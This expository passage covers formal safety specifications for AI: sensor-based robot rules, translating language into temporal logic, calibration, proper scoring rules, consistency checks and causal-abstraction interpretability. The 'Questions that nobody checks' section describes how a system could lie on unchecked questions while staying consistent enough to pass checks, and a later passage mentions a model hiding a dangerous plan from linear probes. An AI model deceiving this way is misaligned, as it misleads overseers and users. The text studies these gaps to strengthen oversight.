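An engineer can also avoid categories such as "pedestrian" and write the rule in terms of quantities that a sensor measures directly. Corsi and colleagues built a robot controller in this way. A large model reads the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers between $-1$ and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this list, $z$, together with the sensor readings, $s$, and chooses the action. Indoors, the readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner. The rules have this form:

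$$\forall z:\quad s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{action}(s,z) \notin \text{Unsafe}$$

For example, $R$ could be the set of readings with an obstacle just ahead, and the unsafe action would be to move forward. The rule has to hold for every $z$, so it doesn't matter what the large model perceives or hallucinates, and a verifier needs to analyze only the small network.

The verifier certified 78.9 percent of the small network's possible inputs in the indoor task and 99.4 percent in a simple two-dimensional one. Because it works by sampling, the certificate is statistical, giving 99.99 percent confidence that at most 0.5 percent of the certified region violates the rules. For inputs outside the region, a shield checks the action. In simulation, violations occurred in up to 2.7 percent of runs without the shield and in none with it. The shield lowered the indoor success rate from 73.1 to 71.3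 percent with one large model and from 80.1 to 68.2 percent with another.

On a physical robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and a 27.8 percent collision rate without it. Eighteen runs are too few to establish a low rate, since a robot that collided in 15 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 18 without a collision.

This approach reduces the grounding problem more than the other two do, because errors in measured distance are usually small enough to cover with a margin. If the scanner is accurate to 3 cm, the engineer adds 3 cm to the required distance. A margin can't correct an error about whether a pedestrian is present. A distance sensor can still fail completely, though, for instance when a laser beam passes through a glass door.

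The drawback is that many rules depend on what an object is. A car that stops for anything in its path will stop for a plastic bag, and it will not yield to someone waiting at the curb. Corsi and colleagues give an example of a rule their method cannot express, that a robot shouldn't place a glass cup near the edge of a table. The method suits collision avoidance well, but it cannot express most traffic law.

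### From plain language to logic

Few people can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried to have language models translate ordinary sentences into it. Schön and colleagues tested this on 678 errands for a robot, 1,992 sentences whose formulas have structures absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a rover in a mine. A translation counted as correct if a program confirmed that it was logically equivalent to the reference formula. The table gives the percentage of correct translations.

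| Translator | Errands | New structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Schön and colleagues' own system | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Best small language model, with extra training | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best small language model, without it | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

Schön and colleagues built their system to run on the robot itself. It is a classifier that picks from fixed options, so every output is a valid formula, though it may still have the wrong meaning. The translator in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced valid formulas 93.7 percent of the time on a harder test, but only 27.8 percent of its outputs matched the intended meaning. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in 2024, scored between 13 and 15 percent on that test after seeing five examples. Newer models would probably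 do better.

These errors matter less when an expert can check the formula, as with a traffic rule that needs checking only once before thousands of cars use it. A rover that takes new commands all day has no expert to check each formula, and at 97.2 percent accuracy it would misinterpret about three commands in every hundred. A second model can translate the formula back into a sentence for the user to check, although both models may make the same mistake.

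High scores also don't measure grounding, as *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out about earlier benchmarks with near-perfect results. In the mine-rover test, the translator chooses from 36 atomic propositions that the designers fixed in advance. One proposition is true when a person is nearby, and one rule requires the rover to hold still whenever that proposition is true. A model can translate the rule perfectly, but the rover will still drive on if its sensors miss the person.

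## Calibration and consistency, the parts of honesty with exact definitions

A rover that sometimes misses people would be safer if it also reported the probability that nobody was there, because it could slow down whenever that probability was low. But the report only helps if the probabilities are good. Two exact conditions apply to the probabilities a system states: calibration compares them with what later happens, and consistency compares them with one another. Each covers part of honesty, which people usually understand as saying what one believes.

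### Calibration

The statistician Philip Dawid set out a standard definition in 1982, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain with a weather forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every number $t$, it rains on a share $t$ of the days for which the forecast was $t$:

$$\Pr[\text{rain}\mid\text{forecast}=t]=t$$

A single forecast can't violate this condition. If the forecast was a 70 percent chance of rain and the day stayed dry, that may have been one of the three dry days in ten. Calibration therefore depends on many runs together, and on the weather, which is outside the system. Measuring it from a limited record requires grouping similar forecasts to compare them with outcomes, and the measured error depends on the grouping.

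A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster says "90 percent" on 20 days out of 100 and "15 percent" on the other 80, and it rains on 18 of the first group and 12 of the second. This forecaster is also calibrated, and far more useful.

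A forecaster can also be calibrated while misreporting their beliefs every day. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 60 percent on ten days and 80 percent on ten others, but says 70 percent on all twenty. If the forecaster's beliefs are right, it rains on about 14 of the 20 days, so the stated forecasts are calibrated even though none of them matches what the forecaster believed.

### Scores that reward reporting one's real probability

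A scoring rule gives each forecast a number once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The best-known example, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. If a forecaster's real probability is $q$ and the reported one is $p$, the expected score is:

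$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

Without the square, the rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7 and reports $p$, the expected absolute difference is $0.7-0.4p$. This penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.

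The Brier score also distinguishes between the forecasters whom calibration could not tell apart. The one who always says 30 percent averages 0.21, and the more discriminating one averages 0.12. The forecaster who said 70 percent on all twenty days receives an extra penalty of 0.01 per day for misreporting. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy in 1956 characterized the proper scoring rules for a finite number of outcomes, and researchers in the 1970s applied such rules in meteorology, economics and psychology.

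The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score and that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. The second assumption can fail if the forecaster is influential. For example, a forecaster might announce that a bank has a 99 percent chance of failing, which leads customers to withdraw their money and makes the bank fail. The forecast then scores almost perfectly. A forecaster's score also isn't enough to tell whether they were honest, because a sincere forecaster with poor information may score worse than a well-informed one who slightly misreports every probability.

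### The Dutch book

Consistency can be checked without knowing any outcomes. Suppose a forecaster's probability for an event $A$ is the price at which they will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if $A$ happens. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to $A$ and 0.6 to not-$A$ will buy both tickets for a total of 1.20. Exactly one of them pays out, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whatever happens. A forecaster who gives 0.4 to each will sell both tickets for 0.80 and have to pay out 1, which also loses 0.20. The forecaster avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

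Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Similar arguments support the other rules of probability, and prices that obey all the rules leave no Dutch book to find. For a forecaster $F$ that returns a probability for each question, three of the rules are:

$$F(A)+F(\text{not }A)=1$$
$$F(A)\le F(B)\quad\text{if } A \text{ implies } B$$
$$F(A)\cdot F(B \text{ given } A)=F(A\text{ and }B)$$

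Each rule relates a system's answers to several questions, so each is a hyperproperty. None of them requires the answers to be true. Someone who is certain that the Moon landings were staged can be consistent if they are also certain that the Moon rocks are fake and that thousands of engineers kept quiet.

### Consistency checks on AI systems

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies consistency rules to tasks where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. The researchers found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse again. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record, which breaks a monotonicity condition.

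*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the Dutch book to measure how inconsistent a language model's forecasts are. The researchers generated sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, asked the model for a probability on each one separately, and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. The simulated market adjusts its prices as the trader bets, so the profit is smaller than it would be at fixed prices. For a question and its negation, the profit is 0.01 if the model's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.06 if they are 0.89 and 0.01, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by the same amount. This makes sense, because an error of a few points matters more near certainty. The researchers had to choose a threshold for failure, and they chose 0.01.

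OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58 percent of question pairs from forecasting sites and 52 percent of pairs made from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question reworded the first. It did better when one event implied the other, failing on 27 and 18 percent of pairs, respectively. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

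Among the models tested, those with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. On the questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities (the third formula above) had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. This is promising for long-range forecasts, because consistency can be checked years before the outcomes are known. But the sample of models was small, and stronger models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

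But making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers to fit together. The adjustments improved consistency on the rules they targeted, but not reliably on other rules. A forecaster can also pass many of the checks with no knowledge of the world, since answering 50 percent to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules in the study, including negation. Consistency is therefore a useful proxy for accuracy among forecasters not trained to be consistent, but probably a poor training target by itself.

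### How well current models are calibrated

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions need calculation, and some have answers that almost nobody could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

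The Brier score reflects both calibration and accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 percent confidence every time, it would have been calibrated overall and scored 0.143. Its actual score was lower, which means that its stated probabilities also helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Models can do much worse on problems at the edge of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50 percent chance of resolving, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. After an audit, 87 problems counted.

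| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities imply about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. The model chose its own problems, but that doesn't explain the miscalibration, since a calibrated forecaster's 70 percent forecasts should come true 70 percent of the time even if we discard every forecast below 50. The ranking was still informative, since a random solved problem had a higher stated probability than a random unsolved one about 71 percent of the time. A mathematician could use these probabilities to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate how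 likely the model is to solve it.

### Why training and grading push models to guess

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, to the way developers train and grade models. Their first argument concerns pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. They divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The pretrained model assigns each statement $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to $E$.

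One can turn this model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a share $a$ of all errors. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model produces one of them with a probability of at least $a$. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a share $b$ of genuine text. If the model gives the accepted statements about the same total probability as the training distribution does, it must put roughly $b$ of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements there can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, so the rest falls on errors. The classifier's own error rate, measured on an equal mix of genuine text and random errors, is $(a+b)/2$. Adding the two parts gives:

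$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classifier}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and the total probability the training distribution gives them. It is a weak measure of miscalibration. Ordinary pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

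So a calibrated model that can't tell true statements from false ones will produce false ones. Birthdays are the clearest example, because each person has 364 wrong dates and no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning relies on an estimate by Alan Turing, which uses the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. The theorem subtracts correction terms from this bound, which come to about 2 percentage points with 100 million training examples.

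The argument assumes that the training text contains no errors, and real text would probably make things worse. The birthday result also relies on some unrealistic simplifying assumptions: each fact is random, independent of all others and expressible in only one way, and users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data.

"Calibrated" also has a different meaning here, since it describes the model's probabilities over text. A pretrained model that is unsure of a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, then states one as fact. Its probabilities can be perfectly calibrated even when the user receives a confident falsehood. Later training has to break this kind of calibration to stop the falsehoods, for example by teaching the model to say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

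The theorem doesn't prevent that. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes other researchers' proof of a stronger claim, that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program never hallucinates if it has a fixed list of facts and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Their second argument is about why the errors survive later training. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade in this way. They propose that graders state a threshold $t$ with each question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, its expected score is then:

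$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $q>t$. With $t=0.75$, an error loses three points, and a test-taker who is 60 percent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering. People still have to choose $t$, and the right value depends on the use. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than getting an elevator's capacity wrong.

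### How much the argument explains

The algebra proves that guessing raises expected scores on these benchmarks. The claim that benchmark scores are the main reason models guess is empirical, and the evidence for it is weaker. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the 2025 paper he co-wrote "entirely theoretical". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* lists human feedback as another cause, because raters prefer answers that agree with them.

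The 2026 paper also tests four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 factual questions with the penalty stated in each prompt. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

Smaller models may not follow the stated rule. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a prompt line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

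Moon also, in effect, tested consistency. A model with a fixed probability of being right is inconsistent if it declines a question at a low threshold but answers it at a higher one. Without the extra line, individual models broke this rule on up to 40 percent of questions. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so poor self-assessment can't be the whole explanation.

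These results show that a high abstention rate is poor evidence of calibration. They don't refute the proposal to change the benchmarks, which is meant to alter what developers train for. Moon had more success with software outside the model that compares the model's corrected confidence with the threshold $t$ and decides whether to release the answer. Raising $t$ then can't increase the number of answers, whatever the network does. But the correction depends on labeled questions, and it worked less well on a different set of questions.

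### Who resolves the questions

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, points out that a model can't compute its own calibration target, because that requires a source of truth outside the model. A weather service can check its rain forecasts with a gauge and a rule chosen once, such as counting any day with at least 0.2 mm as wet. When a model answers in text, someone has to decide whether each answer was right.

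That decision can change the results. Moon graded replies with both a language model and a program that looked for accepted answers. On 60 replies where the two disagreed, labels from a blind review matched the language model 86.7 percent of the time and the program 10 percent of the time. Some of Moon's conclusions about the models' self-assessment depended on which grader he used. Kalai and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a user asks about phones and means landlines but the model answers about cellphones, so nobody can grade the answer from the text alone.

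Deciding whether a model has solved a problem takes some judgment even in mathematics. Khaitan and colleagues counted solutions whose proofs a computer had checked, but a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written. In one problem, the written statement allowed a number to be zero, which made the equation trivial, so the model's solution was correct for that version but useless for the real conjecture. The researchers removed this problem, four others whose wording was faulty or unclear, and eight that someone had already solved before the model gave its probabilities. Without these corrections, the count would have been 13 of 100 instead of 9 of 87.

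Forecasters can reduce this work by fixing detailed resolution criteria in advance, as prediction markets do. This works well for questions about elections and prices, but much less well for questions like "Will this advice turn out to be good for the patient?"

### Questions that nobody checks

If a system states its real probabilities on every question that will be checked but lies on the rest, it gets the same Brier score as a system that never lies, because the score covers only the checked questions.

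Random checks help if the system can't predict which questions people will check. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 but reports 1. If someone checks the question, misreporting raises its expected penalty by 0.09. If people check one question in a hundred, the increase falls to 0.0009. Honest reporting is still the best policy for a system that only maximizes its score, but a very small reward for pleasing the user would outweigh the penalty. A system that can recognize an uncheckable question, such as what would have happened if a company had not released a product, faces no penalty for misreporting.

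Consistency checks do cover questions whose answers can't be checked, and they may catch a careless liar, but a careful one would pass. A system that privately puts the chance that a product is dangerous at 30 percent can report 10 percent and adjust its answers about injuries, lawsuits and recalls to fit. Its answers would satisfy all ten of the rules that Paleka and colleagues used, because an honest system that believed the product was safer would give the same answers.

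## Causal abstraction as a language for claims about a network's internals

Consistency checks can't catch a system whose false answers all fit together, so catching it requires looking at how it produces those answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes internally. They make claims such as "this layer stores the sum of the first two numbers" or "this direction represents danger", which need a definition before anyone can prove or refute them.

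An early approach was the probe, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input). A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that quantity, but the network may never use it.

Under causal abstraction, a simple algorithm describes a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied this idea to trained networks, using a test called the interchange intervention.

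### Swapping a stored sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then the third. The hypothesis is a small causal model:

$$S=x+y,\qquad \text{output}=S+z$$

The researcher also picks out a block of neurons, $L$, as the place where the network stores $S$. To test this, they run the network on $(4,5,6)$ and record the activations in $L$. Then they run it on $(1,2,3)$, but overwrite $L$ with the recorded activations before computing the later layers. In the algorithm, $S$ becomes 9 while $z$ stays 3, so the output should be 12 instead of 6.

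A result of 12 does not show which two inputs the block adds. A block that stored $x+z$ or $y+z$ would also give 12, because each number in $(4,5,6)$ is 3 larger than the matching number in $(1,2,3)$. A less regular input, such as $(4,6,9)$, would give a different result for each sum.

| What $L$ stores | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 12 | 13 |
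| $x+z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 16 |
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

The general definition needs an alignment, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes as having two parts. The first divides the network's neurons into one block for each variable, plus a block of leftovers. The second is a function for each block that translates its activations into a value of the variable. Let $\tau$ stand for all these functions together, and let $\omega(i)$ be the change to the network that matches a change $i$ to the algorithm. The algorithm $A$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ if, for every input $x$ and every $i$:

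$$\tau(\text{state}(N,x,\omega(i)))=\text{state}(A,x,i)$$

With single-digit inputs, the adder has a million ordered pairs of inputs, and a computer can test them all. With text, researchers can test only a sample, and they report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in a Llama model, calls the algorithm an abstraction only if every pair in the dataset matches.

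This property differs from those in earlier sections because no set of ordinary runs can show whether it holds. One network may add $x$ and $y$ first, while another adds $y$ and $z$ first. Their outputs are identical, but the hypothesis is true of only one of them.

### Alignment maps

Networks often don't give each variable its own neurons. Suppose two neurons hold mixtures of $S$ and $z$:

$$h_1=0.6S+0.8z,\qquad h_2=0.8S-0.6z,\qquad \text{output}=1.4h_1+0.2h_2$$

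On $(1,2,3)$ the neurons hold 4.2 and 0.6, and on $(4,5,6)$ they hold 10.2 and 3.6. Swapping only $h_1$ gives an output of 14.4, and swapping only $h_2$ gives 6.6, so neither neuron stores $S$. But $0.6h_1+0.8h_2$ equals $S$, and $0.8h_1-0.6h_2$ equals $z$. The researcher can convert the activations on $(1,2,3)$ into these two coordinates, replace $S$ with 9, its value on $(4,5,6)$, and convert back. The neurons then hold 7.8 and 5.4, and the output is 12.

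A reversible translation of this kind is an alignment map, $\phi$. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced an automatic way to find one. The researcher decides how many coordinates each variable gets, and a computer then adjusts $\phi$, but not the network, until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. In the original version, $\phi$ is a rotation, as it almost is here, so it can only mix the neurons linearly.

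### With any map allowed, any algorithm fits

The definition of abstraction doesn't require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the definition is nearly empty. If each layer may have any reversible map, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The proof covers swaps of values that some actual input would produce, which are the swaps researchers use. It makes five assumptions:

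- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as the set of all finite texts does.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one of its own and leave one spare in every layer.
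- The network performs the task correctly.

The adder shows the idea of the proof. Each input produces different activations, so $\phi$ can identify the input and compute $x+y$, even if the network itself never adds those two numbers. It puts this sum in one coordinate and a record of the whole input in the others. After the swap, the coordinates hold the sum 9 and a record of $(1,2,3)$. No ordinary run produces this combination, so $\phi$ can be defined to translate it back into activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12. The test succeeds, but $\phi$ has carried out the algorithm's computation.

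The second assumption matters most. If a layer held only $x+z$ and $y$, the inputs $(1,2,3)$ and $(3,2,1)$ would produce the same values there, so no map could recover $x+y$, which is 3 for the first input and 5 for the second. Large networks seem to discard much less. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct if it computes with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models but seems to hold in practice.

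The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists. That map could be too intricate to learn from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps.

### Perfect scores on networks that know nothing

In their first task, a small network receives four groups of numbers and has to say whether "the first two groups are equal" and "the last two groups are equal" have the same truth value. One candidate algorithm makes the two comparisons separately and then combines them. With linear maps, its accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. With a nonlinear map, itself a small reversible neural network, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80 percent. A different algorithm, which copies the first group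 before comparing anything, stayed near 50 percent with every map. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. The model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to supply the name "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Nonlinear maps reached 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size, although those models can't do the task.

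The theorem doesn't cover those models, because it assumes that the network performs the task. The maps must have learned much of the task themselves, since the search trains them on the task's correct answers. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps on the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

Despite the perfect scores, accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training examples. A researcher who tested only on familiar names would have missed this, so any such experiment seems to need at least unfamiliar test data and a randomly initialized copy of the model.

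### Several algorithms for one network

Ambiguity can arise even without complicated maps. Suppose the block $L$ in the adder holds $x$ and $y$ separately, and a later layer adds them. Every swap gives the same output as it would if $L$ held their sum, so both descriptions pass, although they place the addition in different parts of the network.

Circuits have the same problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* includes a toy network with two binary inputs and six components, which combines the components' outputs by XOR (written $\oplus$), giving 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network always returns $x_2$. Its first component computes $x_2$, its second $x_1$, and its fourth $x_1 \oplus x_2$. The first component alone reproduces the network's behavior. So do the second and fourth together, since $x_1\oplus(x_1\oplus x_2)=x_2$, and neither can be left out. Anyone making a claim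 about "the circuit" therefore has to decide whether it means the smallest one.

Sutter and colleagues cite others' proof that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking whether two networks work the same way, without trying to identify how they work. They alter components that do not affect a network's behavior, producing many variants that should all share its algorithm. Then they check whether a second network's internal activations resemble those of the first as closely as the variants' activations do.

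They tried this on six hand-written methods for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four methods sort the numbers and two count them, with 100 networks for each method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between the sorting and counting methods. A developer could use such a score to assess whether a new model does a task the same way as an older, well-studied one. The similarity measure is linear, so it shares the main assumption of linear alignment maps.

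### Restricting the map, or charging for it

The obvious response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in directions or flat subspaces of their activations. The evidence for it is decent but incomplete. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use nonlinear codes. If a model stored a dangerous plan nonlinearly, a linear search could miss it.

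Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Take a network with a yes-or-no variable and three neurons. Neurons $a$ and $c$ both copy the variable (1 for yes, 0 for no), but later layers don't use $a$. The output is $2b+c$, and neuron $b$ is always 0 in ordinary runs, so the output then equals $c$.

A researcher who looks only at $a$ and $b$ might test the direction halfway between them. The two neurons hold $(0,0)$ for a "no" input and $(1,0)$ for a "yes" input. Replacing the "no" input's component along that direction with the "yes" input's gives $(0.5,0.5)$, and the output becomes $2\times0.5+0=1$. The opposite swap gives $(0.5,-0.5)$ and an output of $-1+1=0$. Both outputs are correct, so accuracy is 100 percent, even though $b$ is the same for every input and the output doesn't depend on $a$.

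*Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which linear maps find false variables of this sort and shows experimentally that some types of linear map do find them. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper recommends harder tests, together with more expressive maps when simple methods fail, because the real variable may be encoded nonlinearly.

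Another reply is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers debated the same issue for probes, since a large probe can memorize its answers. They proposed measuring how well a probe can memorize, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it. Sutter and colleagues note that this debate was never settled, and they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity. Choosing a penalty once and for all still gives an exact condition, but two reasonable penalties may favor different algorithms.

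### Stated assumptions

If the result depends on assumptions, researchers could at least list them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow this norm from econometrics, where a paper that makes a causal claim is expected to state the conditions under which its data would support that claim. They chose ten well-known interpretability papers to cover several methods, and one person coded each paper on four questions.

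None of the ten papers had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None contained a test that could have refuted an assumption, though three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a success measure, such as accuracy after a swap, as proof of the causal claim, and three more did so with caveats. The two that distinguished the measure from the claim were about how such measures fail.

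Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again no paper had a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a success measure for an argument, depending on how strictly disagreements were resolved. This extension adds little, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract is unlikely to contain a section on assumptions. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. It is still plausible that people tend to report accuracy and leave their assumptions unstated, given the limits on what the swap tests above can distinguish.

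### Confidence and proof

Accuracy measured on a sample of swaps is only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculates bounds on the true accuracy that stay valid even if a researcher checks the results after every swap and stops when they look good. The researcher first has to declare which inputs and swaps the claim covers.

The probability of swapping each neuron can decide whether a simplified network is certified. In one experiment, simplified versions of a digit classifier kept 64 to 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer. When each kept neuron had a 50 percent chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the original on about 69 percent of tests, and none could be certified at 90 percent agreement. When the chance was 10 percent, several were certified, and the best, with an estimated 99 percent agreement, needed only 64 tests.

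Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the recipient. A circuit of three attention heads (components that move information between words) recovered about 96 percent of the model's behavior, and 110 tests were enough to certify that it recovered at least 90 percent. Asiaee states that these bounds address estimation, not whether the abstraction captures the right causal structure. The same method could certify with high confidence that a randomly initialized Pythia model matches an algorithm under a nonlinear map.

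*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* checks circuits with proofs instead of sampled inputs. A circuit keeps some of a network's components and fixes the others at constant values. The method gives the circuit and the full network the same input and uses a verifier to prove that their outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other for every input in a region. A second type of proof covers every value that the components outside the circuit could take for inputs in the region.

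The researchers compared these circuits with ones chosen by testing sample inputs, on four small image-recognition tasks. The proven circuits always stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while the sampled ones did so in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases, depending on the task. The proven circuits were slightly larger, with about 19 components on average for small color photographs, against 16 for the sampled ones. Finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one, and the method has the same limits on network size as other verification methods.

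### What a variable means

A claim about a network's internals can therefore pass the test for a formal specification. People have to choose the algorithm, the class of maps, the inputs and swaps, and the required accuracy only once, and a computer can then score every swap without further human judgment.

The condition does not depend on the variable's name, so renaming $S$ "danger" would not change the result of any swap in the adder. The label "$x+y$" is still exact, because the formula gives $S$ a value for every input. No formula defines which requests are dangerous, so to test whether a block of neurons stores "this request is dangerous", someone has to decide whether each test prompt is dangerous.

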